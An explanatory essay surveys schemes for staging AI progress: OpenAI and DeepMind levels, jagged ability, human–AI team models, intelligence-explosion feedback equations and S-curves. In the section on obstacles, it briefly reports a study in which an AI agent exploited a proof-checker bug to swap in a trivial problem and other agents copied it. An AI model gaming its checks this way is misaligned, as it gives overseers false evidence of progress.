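Seismologists rank earthquakes by magnitude, but they don't expect a fault to produce a magnitude 5, then a 6, then a 7. Cold water heated to 80 degrees passes through 50 because temperature changes continuously. A frog embryo's stages have a stronger reason for their order, since each stage makes the next one possible.

The performance levels are ordered by definition. Any system above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th, so no system can be Expert without meeting the standard for Competent. We therefore learn little about AI from this order. The order also doesn't guarantee a useful pause between levels. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started in 2017 with only the rules of chess and overtook the strongest chess program of the time after about four hours of training.

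*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, treats the levels as a space in which to locate systems, with no single threshold. Morris and colleagues expected systems to move through that space unevenly, and thought one that could learn new skills might advance especially fast. They also worried that a system might gain strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which suggests they did not think abilities had to arrive in a fixed order.

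### OpenAI's five levels from 2022 to 2026

Each of OpenAI's five levels names a different ability, so AI could turn out to develop them in a different order. Bloomberg reported the scheme in July 2024. Level 1 is chatbots, which converse. Level 2 is reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3 is agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Level 4 is innovators, which help with invention, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

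The main products appeared in roughly this order. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Wide use followed the same order. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, date the spread of chatbots at work to March 2023, of reasoning models to January 2025 and of agents to January 2026. But they chose these categories in hindsight, so their dates are weaker evidence for the order than a forecast made in 2022 would have been.

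The order looks less firm if we count first attempts. In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself tasks and carry them out. It often got stuck, but it was recognisably an agent, and it appeared about eighteen months before o1-preview. If "help with invention" includes narrow systems, Level 4 began before Level 1, because DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply some matrices in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released.

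A defender of the scheme could reasonably reply that the levels describe general-purpose systems, and that Auto-GPT worked too badly to count. But OpenAI published no standard a system must meet to qualify as an agent, so critics and defenders can disagree about whether to include Auto-GPT.

The mathematical work of 2026 is harder to dismiss. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even if many of the unchecked results fail, a system that produces hundreds of new theorems is surely helping with invention.

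Level 3 was not finished by then, although agents had some striking successes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the manuscripts and an AI system that translated a code base of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which agents broke down over long tasks. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30 per cent of 175 tasks by themselves. In a simulated vending business, every model tested failed in some runs and could not recover.

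These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and later agents are much better, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do by October 2026. The weakness has persisted, though, since Margondai and colleagues still counted reliability over long tasks as a human advantage in July 2026. They also cite Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which reported that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The robots' failures are evidence against the broader claim that machines learn to act before they learn to discover, but not against OpenAI's or DeepMind's levels, which are mainly about cognitive work.

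In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This order has held up well, contrary to the intuition that machines must gain abilities in the same order as children.

A small chance of error at each step may explain why agents lag behind mathematicians. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step will finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time, so steady progress on single steps could look like a sudden improvement in agents. People do better than this arithmetic suggests because they notice and correct their mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) calls this self-monitoring "metacognition" and presumes that its absence,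 among other gaps, holds back the move from chatbots to full agents.

When a model writes a proof in Lean, the proof checker does some of this monitoring by rejecting bad steps, and the model can easily try again. When an agent orders the wrong stock for a shop, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and the agent cannot undo the order. If this is the reason, whether AI can do a task early or late depends on how easily someone can detect a mistake, and OpenAI's levels do not divide tasks that way.

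Among general-purpose systems, the levels began in roughly the order OpenAI gave, but Level 4 began before Level 3 was complete. This overlap is compatible with the levels starting in a fixed order, but it makes the scheme much less useful for identifying which period the world is in, because the world can be in two or three at once.

### Uneven ability and the single label

Researchers call this kind of uneven ability jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes failures that are local and opaque. A model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to one that looks similar, and changing the phrasing or format may reverse the result. Users therefore cannot tell from a model's average accuracy whether to trust it on a particular task.

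Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the unevenness in *A Definition of AGI*. They scored models on ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of intelligence, with up to 10 points for each and a total of 100 representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

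GPT-5's average mark put it a little over halfway to AGI, while its highest marks put it at AGI and its lowest showed no progress towards it. The data don't determine which of these summaries is correct, and each puts the start of the AGI phase at a different date.

DeepMind's rule is close to grading a system by its worst abilities, so the label it gives leading models has hardly changed. Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI in 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that systems of about 2024 still reached only that level. Genewein and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind and use "AGI" to mean the Competent level, wrote in 2026 that current models were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The label did not reflect how far the same family of technology had advanced in those three years, from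 competent short essays to hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

The rule could also produce an apparent jump. If a model lagged behind the median person only in memory, improving its memory alone would raise its general grade from Emerging to Competent or higher. Genewein and colleagues likewise think that the first system to reach the human level in every area will already exceed it on many tasks.

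Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses, a practice they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier conversations. This may be good enough for many jobs, so a low score on a test of one ability does not always delay a system's use at work. It may also make observers think the model has the missing ability.

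Several researchers have responded by giving up the single label. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treated generality as all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of it, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) follows up the original levels with a profile of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. Testers would give the same unseen tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the share of people the system outperformed on each faculty.

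Such a profile could help with advance warning by identifying the ability that an AI system still lacks, as early aeroplanes lacked range. So far it is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrated it with invented systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also say researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Without that evidence, a forecaster who saw a faculty improve would not know which jobs would be affected.

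Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit it is awkward that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Engelbart had accepted in 1962 that tools could make people more intelligent in this way. Under a stage scheme, a system could therefore enter a new stage because somebody gave it better tools, without any change to the model.

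### A separate sequence for each domain

Kulveit and Hadshar also avoided the single label, by giving each domain its own sequence of three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have comparable power but different strengths, so a team of both outperforms either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, and human contributions to a team are negligible or harmful. In 2023, they put chess in the AI period and suggested that programming, visual art and trading were in the cyborg period.

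This scheme has the most usable criterion for when a period starts, because an experimenter can measure how well people alone, AI alone and both together perform in a domain. The domain shows complementarity if the team does best, and people's part in it is over once adding a person no longer improves the results.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) looks like an example of the cyborg period. According to the report, language models wrote most of its prose, while researchers supplied the outlines and judgement and removed errors, including citations to papers that did not exist. Nobody wrote the same report with people alone or models alone, so we cannot say whether the team did better than either would have. We cannot say this for most workplaces either, because few employers run the comparison that the criterion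 requires.

Kulveit and Hadshar made only a weak claim about order. They thought some domains might never enter an AI period, and others might have a very short cyborg period or skip it entirely. They also doubted that anyone could accurately predict the order in which domains would change, although they thought that order mattered a great deal. For instance, governments might be better prepared for what followed if AI improved cooperation between them before it automated AI research, but would have less time if AI research was automated first.

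The size of a domain is also a choice. Programming includes writing a short function, which AI may do best alone, and deciding what a hospital's records system should do, which may still need a team. Kulveit and Hadshar conceded that a finer division might be more helpful. With small enough domains, an experimenter could identify each period quite clearly, but the cyborg period would then have thousands of starting dates.

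### From capability to social change

Sarma and colleagues describe three stages in the spread of an AI capability. The first, capability existence, begins when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, begins when people have integrated the capability into widely used products or workflows. The third, societal transformation, begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

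The stages are meant to sort forecasts, so they have no dates. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. The distinction between capability and practical effect also applies to DeepMind's levels. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results.

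The first two stages must come in that order, since nobody can deploy a capability that does not exist. The place of the third, transformation, is less certain, because governments and firms act on what they expect. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because of what future AI might do. If changes in relations between states count as transformation, expectations of AGI could begin to transform the world before anyone has built it.

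Earlier technologies are a poor guide to how long the gaps between these stages will last. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They warn against expecting the same of AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. By Dominski and colleagues' dates, chatbots and reasoning models each took about four months to go from a first prominent release to wide use at work.

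The effects on society have been slower and harder to interpret. Dominski and colleagues estimated how much of each American occupation's work AI could do, then compared changes in employment from early 2023 to early 2026. Occupations in which AI's potential had grown more did not lose jobs overall, but their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation of growth in that potential, while graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern, but the economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the later changes. Whether these changes mark the onset of transformation is open to interpretation, because Sarma and colleagues did not say how large a "significant" effect must be.

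### A roadmap through the brain

All four schemes concern machines that engineers design. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described another route to greater intelligence in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). An emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers could use it to reproduce human intelligence without understanding how intelligence works, then run the emulation faster or in many copies.

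Their roadmap begins with a complete scan of a brain and an inventory of the kinds of parts in it. Researchers would combine these into a database of that brain, then run a simulation that shows basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. The next simulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning, and the last would behave like the individual they scanned. This order is much firmer than OpenAI's because each stage uses what the previous one produced.

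The dates depend on three technologies. Scanning means slicing a preserved brain and imaging it finely enough to trace every connection, modelling means working out from those images how each cell behaves, and computing means having a machine that can run the result. Sandberg and Bostrom could not say how much biological detail an emulation needs, and this is the main source of uncertainty in their estimates. A model of spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second, which they thought a million dollars might buy by 2019. Modelling the electrical behaviour along each cell's branches would take 10^22, which would move the date to 2033. If the random behaviour of single molecules mattered, the date would be 2111.

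The technology that arrives last would largely determine how much warning people get. If computing came last, researchers would first run small or slow emulations, and everyone could watch the cost fall. If modelling came last, the scans and computers would already exist, and people might soon run many fast copies of the first working model. The roadmap's order of stages therefore allows either a gradual or a sudden transition.

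Computing has progressed more slowly than the roadmap's earliest date implied. The first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations a second on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost about 600 million dollars, though chips that calculate less precisely are far cheaper. Scanning has much further to go. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain, along with recordings of activity from tens of thousands of its neurons.

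Modelling may be the hardest part. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and nearly forty years later nobody had a model that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour. The wiring does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Late in 2025, researchers used a Japanese supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons, but they built it from general data about mice rather than copying one animal. By the roadmap's stages, work on mammals has produced partial scans and some simulations that skip the scanning stage. Judging by neuron counts, the human stages are still far off.

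Biological routes to amplifying human intelligence are slower for a different reason: implants need clinical trials, and children take years to grow up. Neuralink first implanted its device, which lets paralysed people control a computer, in January 2024 and counted 21 participants two years later. Such implants still aim to restore lost abilities. In 2023, one research group's implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can choose among embryos by genetic scores, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better scores would raise that figure, but a child from an embryo chosen in 2026 would still not turn twenty until about 2047.

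## Mathematical models that produce phases

Most of these stage schemes give the order of the stages but no calculation of when one would give way to the next. A mathematical model can provide that calculation if its quantities can be measured. Researchers have modelled how AI might replace the person it assists, how it might speed up its own development, and how a technology's progress slows as it nears its limit. Each process can produce phases, but the models require different measurements.

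### From assistance to automation

Kulveit and Hadshar expected a period in which people and AI work best as a team, though they thought some domains might skip it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out conditions under which people and AI would work best together.

Suppose a doctor has to estimate, on a numerical scale, how far a disease has progressed, and an AI system offers its own estimate. Each draws small pieces of evidence, such as test results and symptoms, from a common pool. AI capability, A, is the precision of the AI's evidence, meaning one divided by the variance of its errors. A rises as the AI combines more pieces of evidence. H is the precision of the doctor's evidence. P is the precision of the estimate anyone could make before seeing the patient, based on how the disease usually progresses.

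Information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. Correlation neglect is treating the AI's estimate as if it rested on entirely separate evidence, which makes the doctor count the shared evidence twice.

This mistake can be very large. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent. If both flag it on separate evidence, the chance is 83 per cent. If the AI had read the same scan as the doctor and always gave the same answer, its agreement would add no information. The chance would still be 6.5 per cent, but a doctor with correlation neglect would believe it was 83 per cent.

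In the model, the average squared error is 1/(P + H) for the doctor alone and 1/(P + A) for the AI alone. For a doctor who uses the AI and neglects the overlap, it is

1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A.

The term 1/T is the error the pair would make if their evidence really were separate, and the rest is a penalty for the overlap. Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds. The doctor does better with the AI than without it, which is augmentation, once A exceeds

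(P + H)(2λ − 1).

When λ is below one half, this number is negative, so even a weak AI helps. The AI does better alone than the doctor does with its help once A exceeds

[H − 2λP + √((H − 2λP)² + 8λH(P + H))] / 4λ.

Amin and colleagues illustrate the model with P and H both set to 1. Three different overlaps then produce three different sequences.

| Overlap (λ) | AI starts to help the doctor at | AI alone is best above | Sequence as AI improves |
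|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Any capability | 1.55 | Complementarity, then automation |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.10 | Impairment, complementarity, automation |
| 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.00 | Doctor alone, then AI alone |

At an overlap of 0.45, more than half of the AI's evidence is new to the doctor. When the AI is as capable as the doctor, each has an error of 0.5 alone, and together they have an error of 0.43. The partnership remains best until the AI's capability reaches 1.55. Beyond that, the AI does better alone, because the doctor's double counting adds more error than the doctor's own evidence removes.

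At 0.67, a weak AI makes the doctor less accurate, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. An AI with a capability of 0.3 raises the error from 0.50 to 0.51, because most of its evidence repeats what the doctor already has and the doctor mistakes the repetition for confirmation. At 0.85, the partnership is never the best choice. The AI would need a capability of 1.40 to improve the doctor's work, but it outperforms the doctor at 1.00. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore switch from doctors to AI without ever pairing them.

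The order of phases therefore depends on the domain. Automation comes last in all three sequences, but either of the other two phases can be missing, so the model does not predict one fixed order for all work. It does better within a single domain, where someone who knew the overlap could predict the sequence.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap usually stays about the same as AI improves. If a system draws evidence at random from everything available to it, such as a hospital's digital records, improving it lets it use more evidence, but doctors already know roughly the same share of that evidence. The share can change if the system gains a new source, such as a bedside camera, or if people change what they look at.

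The sequence can therefore run backwards. Suppose the overlap is 0.67, which puts the automation threshold at 1.10, and the AI's capability is 1.2, so the AI does best alone. If doctors stopped rereading scans and examined patients instead, they might reduce the overlap to 0.45 without changing their own capability. The threshold would rise to 1.55, and the partnership would be best again.

In this model, automation always becomes the better option eventually, but only because the people in it never learn to use AI better. If doctors allowed correctly for the evidence they share with the AI, it could never make their decisions worse, and they would improve on its answer as long as they had some evidence of their own. Training could help real doctors do this better, as could a display that separates the AI's new evidence from what they already know, and either would delay automation. The AI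 also needs enough evidence to reach the threshold. At an overlap of 0.1, it would have to be nearly six times as capable as the doctor, and the records it can read may not contain that much information. However, the model leaves out cost, so an employer might automate earlier because AI is cheaper.

To determine when the transition occurs in a particular job, researchers would need to measure P, H, A and λ, and check that people in that job neglect correlation. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap to future work. An employer could get some warning more simply, by regularly comparing the team's results with the AI's results alone. At an overlap of 0.45, the team's advantage shrinks from 0.067 when the AI matches the doctor to 0.014 when the AI's capability reaches 1.4. Accuracy doesn't jump when the new phase begins, because the team and the AI alone are equally accurate at the threshold.

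In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found another threshold of this kind. In their model, a person and an AI each give an answer and a level of confidence, and a rule combines them. The team can beat its better member only if the correlation between their mistakes is below a critical value. With ten possible answers, the critical value is about a third of what it is with two, because their mistakes can differ in more ways. The result does not cover teams that discuss a problem and reach an answer neither member had, which is the kind of partnership Licklider hoped for.

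### When AI does the research

Amin and colleagues assume that AI's capability rises for reasons outside their model, rather than through a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the work of improving AI.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it. Let C be the cumulative research input, which is all the research work that anyone has done so far. Assume that

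S = C^r,

where r is the return to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains returns in terms of doublings. If software becomes twice as efficient when research input doubles, the return is 1, and if it becomes four times as efficient, the return is 2.

Now assume that AI does all the research, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to the software level. With suitable units,

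dC/dt = S.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes similar assumptions in a more detailed model. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds computing hardware fixed and assumes that research labour is proportional to the level of software.

Each time S doubles, the AI workforce can do twice as much research in a month. But the next doubling also takes more work, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, they can find each idea only once, such as the idea of removing duplicated text from training data. To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice the workforce does it. Dividing the work by the workforce, each doubling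 takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last one but takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.

A small difference in r has large effects later. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, would take a little over three years if r is 1.2, five years if it is 1, and about twelve years if it is 0.8. Yet the second doubling would take 5.3 months in the fastest case and 7.1 in the slowest, and ordinary variation in research could easily hide that difference.

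To recognise an accelerating phase, someone would have to measure r precisely enough to tell whether it is above 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one estimate of 1.2 for software, but the range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both acceleration and slowdown. A sudden burst of progress would not be enough evidence either, because Forethought expects an initial speed-up when AI takes over research, and the pace could then fall if returns are too low. An observer would have to see whether later doublings took less time.

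Even a good estimate of r would not show when AI will gain a particular ability. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that models of this kind often measure how efficiently AI can do a fixed amount of work, so they describe an explosion of labour, not strictly of intelligence. A million copies of a competent researcher might discover a great deal, but the equation cannot be used to predict what they would discover.

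### Why the equations reach infinity

If each doubling of software quality takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take about 55 months. At that point the equation gives infinite software quality, which mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up or singularity.

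Growth is faster in a model from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where the first doubling takes about 4.5 months and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. At that pace, the blow-up comes 19 months after the start. The model's equation includes a separate exponent for research labour, so growth can be faster than in the simple model even with the same r. In both models, growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

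Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite progress. When an equation blows up at a particular date, he takes this as a sign that something missing from it must become important before then. This can be seen in a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that this date is now a month away and the population is still finite. Its annual growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The acceleration the curve assumed therefore ended within about a decade of publication, but the population did not fall below the curve until the 1990s.

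For AI, one missing element is the time each trip round the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder with each trip, and each trip takes about a tenth of a second. AI's trips take much longer, since developers may have to train a new model before it can help them build the next. If each trip takes at least a week, only about 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite in that time.

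The level could still grow faster than any exponential. If each trip added the square of the current level, a level of 2 would rise to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then more than three million. Li and colleagues also find that a fixed delay prevents a blow-up in their model but allows this kind of growth. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time, which is how long each trip takes. Generation time is a more practical warning sign than the blow-up date because a laboratory could record it.

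Li and colleagues also model how chance affects the forecast. Improvements arrive at random times, but more often as software gets better. With their illustrative returns and improvements of 10 per cent each, the standard deviation of the time left before blow-up is about 14 per cent of its average, and this percentage does not shrink as the date approaches. If each improvement doubled the software's quality, the figure would be about 37 per cent. Even someone who knew every parameter could therefore give only a range of dates, which would be wider if progress came in larger steps.

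Acceleration would also be hard to detect. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement, knows how often improvements used to arrive, and tests whether they are now arriving faster. If each improvement is 10 per cent and the chance of error is set at 5 per cent, the observer needs about 29 observations under their formula. By then the software would be about 16 times better, and at their illustrative pace about 11 of the 17 months before blow-up would have passed. Real observers see model releases and papers, many of them late, so they would probably need longer. Li and colleagues stress that their dates illustrate the model and do not forecast AI development.

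### Three loops with different delays

Even if better software cannot sustain acceleration by itself, AI could improve chips or help build more of them. Forethought therefore distinguishes three feedback loops, one each for better software, better chips and more chips. It estimates the room for improvement in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective computing power.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
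|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 5 using energy on Earth |

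Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own employees' work as training data. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists, often at other companies, teach their apprentices. Chip production also requires mining, construction and robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

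These reasons are practical, so the order is less strict than when one invention contains another and must come after it. Forethought accepts that the loops could in principle start in any order. But the delays give the expected order some additional support. If AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software would still improve sooner, because training a model takes less time than adapting a factory. The loops also add to each other, so software research would continue after AI began to improve chips.

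The same order could look very different to an observer. In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress alone. Progress accelerates only once factories are automated, starting from about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the bumpy scenario, AI improves software about a thousandfold and then slows down, perhaps for years, before the chip loops speed up. People during the slowdown might reasonably conclude that the explosion was over. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making before anyone notices a pause.

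The software loop, which Forethought expects to start first, would give the least advance warning. Outsiders can watch a company build a chip factory over several years, but a company could automate its software research on computers it already owns. Forethought's probabilities are rough judgements from March 2025 and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

### What could slow the loops

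Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people. They also describe developments that might counter each one.

| Obstacle | How it would slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Cost and natural resources | Money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
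| Limits of neural networks | Today's general approach cannot reach AGI | New methods, which weaker AI might help find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI that chooses better experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas cannot form new ones from raw data | Many systems working together, or learning from direct experience |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can test superhuman systems quickly and reliably | AI that helps to create tests |
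| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and between states |

The feedback equation already accounts for research getting harder, since r measures how much progress additional work brings. A forecaster who lowered r for this reason and then made a separate deduction for it would count the same evidence twice. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work. That would offset decades of rising difficulty at once, though the company could not repeat it without more computers or more efficient AI.

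More researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for experiments. If experiments that nobody can speed up take a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers could finish the project only five times as fast. Genewein and colleagues expect such waits to matter especially in work that depends on the physical world, such as testing a new chip or a biological theory.

The evaluation problem could weaken the loop without reducing the amount of research. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the method, though some reported the cheating and organised a boycott. An AI company with a similar fault in its tests could record rapid progress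 while its software hardly improved, so C in the equation would rise without a matching rise in S.

Genewein and colleagues do not know whether any of these obstacles would slow progress or stop it for years. They expect growth to slow long before a mathematical singularity, but say that nobody knows when, and that there is no earlier case of AI improving itself on which to base a forecast. The equations can therefore show what would follow from a strong loop, but not when an obstacle will end it.

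### Successive S-curves

Growth that starts quickly and then slows as it nears a limit forms an S-curve. The standard equation for one is the logistic equation,

dS/dt = gS(1 − S/K),

where S is now any measure of performance, g is its initial growth rate and K is its ceiling. While S is far below K, the fraction S/K is close to zero and the equation is almost the same as dS/dt = gS, which gives exponential growth. Suppose three technologies start at 1 and initially double every year, but have different ceilings.

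| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |

After five years, a measurement error of 5 per cent could hide the difference between a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling. After ten years, performance with the low ceiling is about half what a forecaster would have predicted by extending the trend. The early data can fit all three curves well without showing when, or whether, the phase will end.

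The slowdown gives some warning. When performance reaches a tenth of the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by a tenth, and in this example it takes a little over three more years to reach half the ceiling. Someone who measured growth very accurately could use those years to prepare. But growth rates also vary for other reasons, such as a delayed product, so treating every fall of a tenth as a warning would produce many false alarms. Real technologies may not follow this smooth curve, and one that suddenly ran out of data or money might slow with much less notice.

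Accelerating growth can also end at a ceiling. Ord points out that an explosive phase might be short and still cover a very large range of capability, because most of the increase comes near its end. The phase's length in years would then be a poor guide to its importance, and people would have little time to notice the first signs of slowing.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a ceiling without using the growth curve. Forethought guesses that the first AI to match the best human experts might need 10^29 computer operations for training. It estimates that a person learns with about 10^24, which suggests that software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Forethought adds about seven orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the human brain, with very wide uncertainty. If growth is exponential, even a large error in the ceiling has a limited effect on when growth would reach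 it. A ceiling a thousand times higher allows about ten more doublings, which would take less than four years at 4.5 months each. An obstacle such as a shortage of data could still end the growth much earlier.

When a technology reaches its performance ceiling, progress can continue if engineers find another with a higher ceiling. If the new technology takes off as the old one slows, overall performance can keep growing smoothly. Something like this happened in telecommunications when engineers moved from telegraph wires to optical fibre, and the bandwidth-distance product alone would not reveal the change of technology. If the replacement comes late, performance plateaus before growing again.

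An S-curve cannot show which technology will come next or when somebody will invent it. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for a new approach when the current one reaches its limits, but consider true changes of approach nearly impossible to predict. A forecaster can still compare an existing alternative with the leading technology, as someone in the early 1950s could have compared rockets with aeroplanes. If neither is close to its ceiling, the two technologies' trends give an approximate date when the alternative will overtake the leader.

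## Experiments and chess records on human–AI teams

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI system do best as a team only until the AI can do better alone. Experimenters can test this by giving the same task to people, to an AI system, and to people using that system. If the model is right, teams should do best when the AI is no stronger than the person, and the AI alone should do best when it is much stronger.

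### Teams in 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that made this three-way comparison. The experiments appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, and their tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Many had several conditions, so together they provided 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between a team and the people or AI working alone.

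Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, and s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overestimate differences. Suppose people score 70 on average when they work alone and 75 when they use AI, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference is half a standard deviation. With 20 people in each group, J is 0.98, so g is 0.49.

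| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
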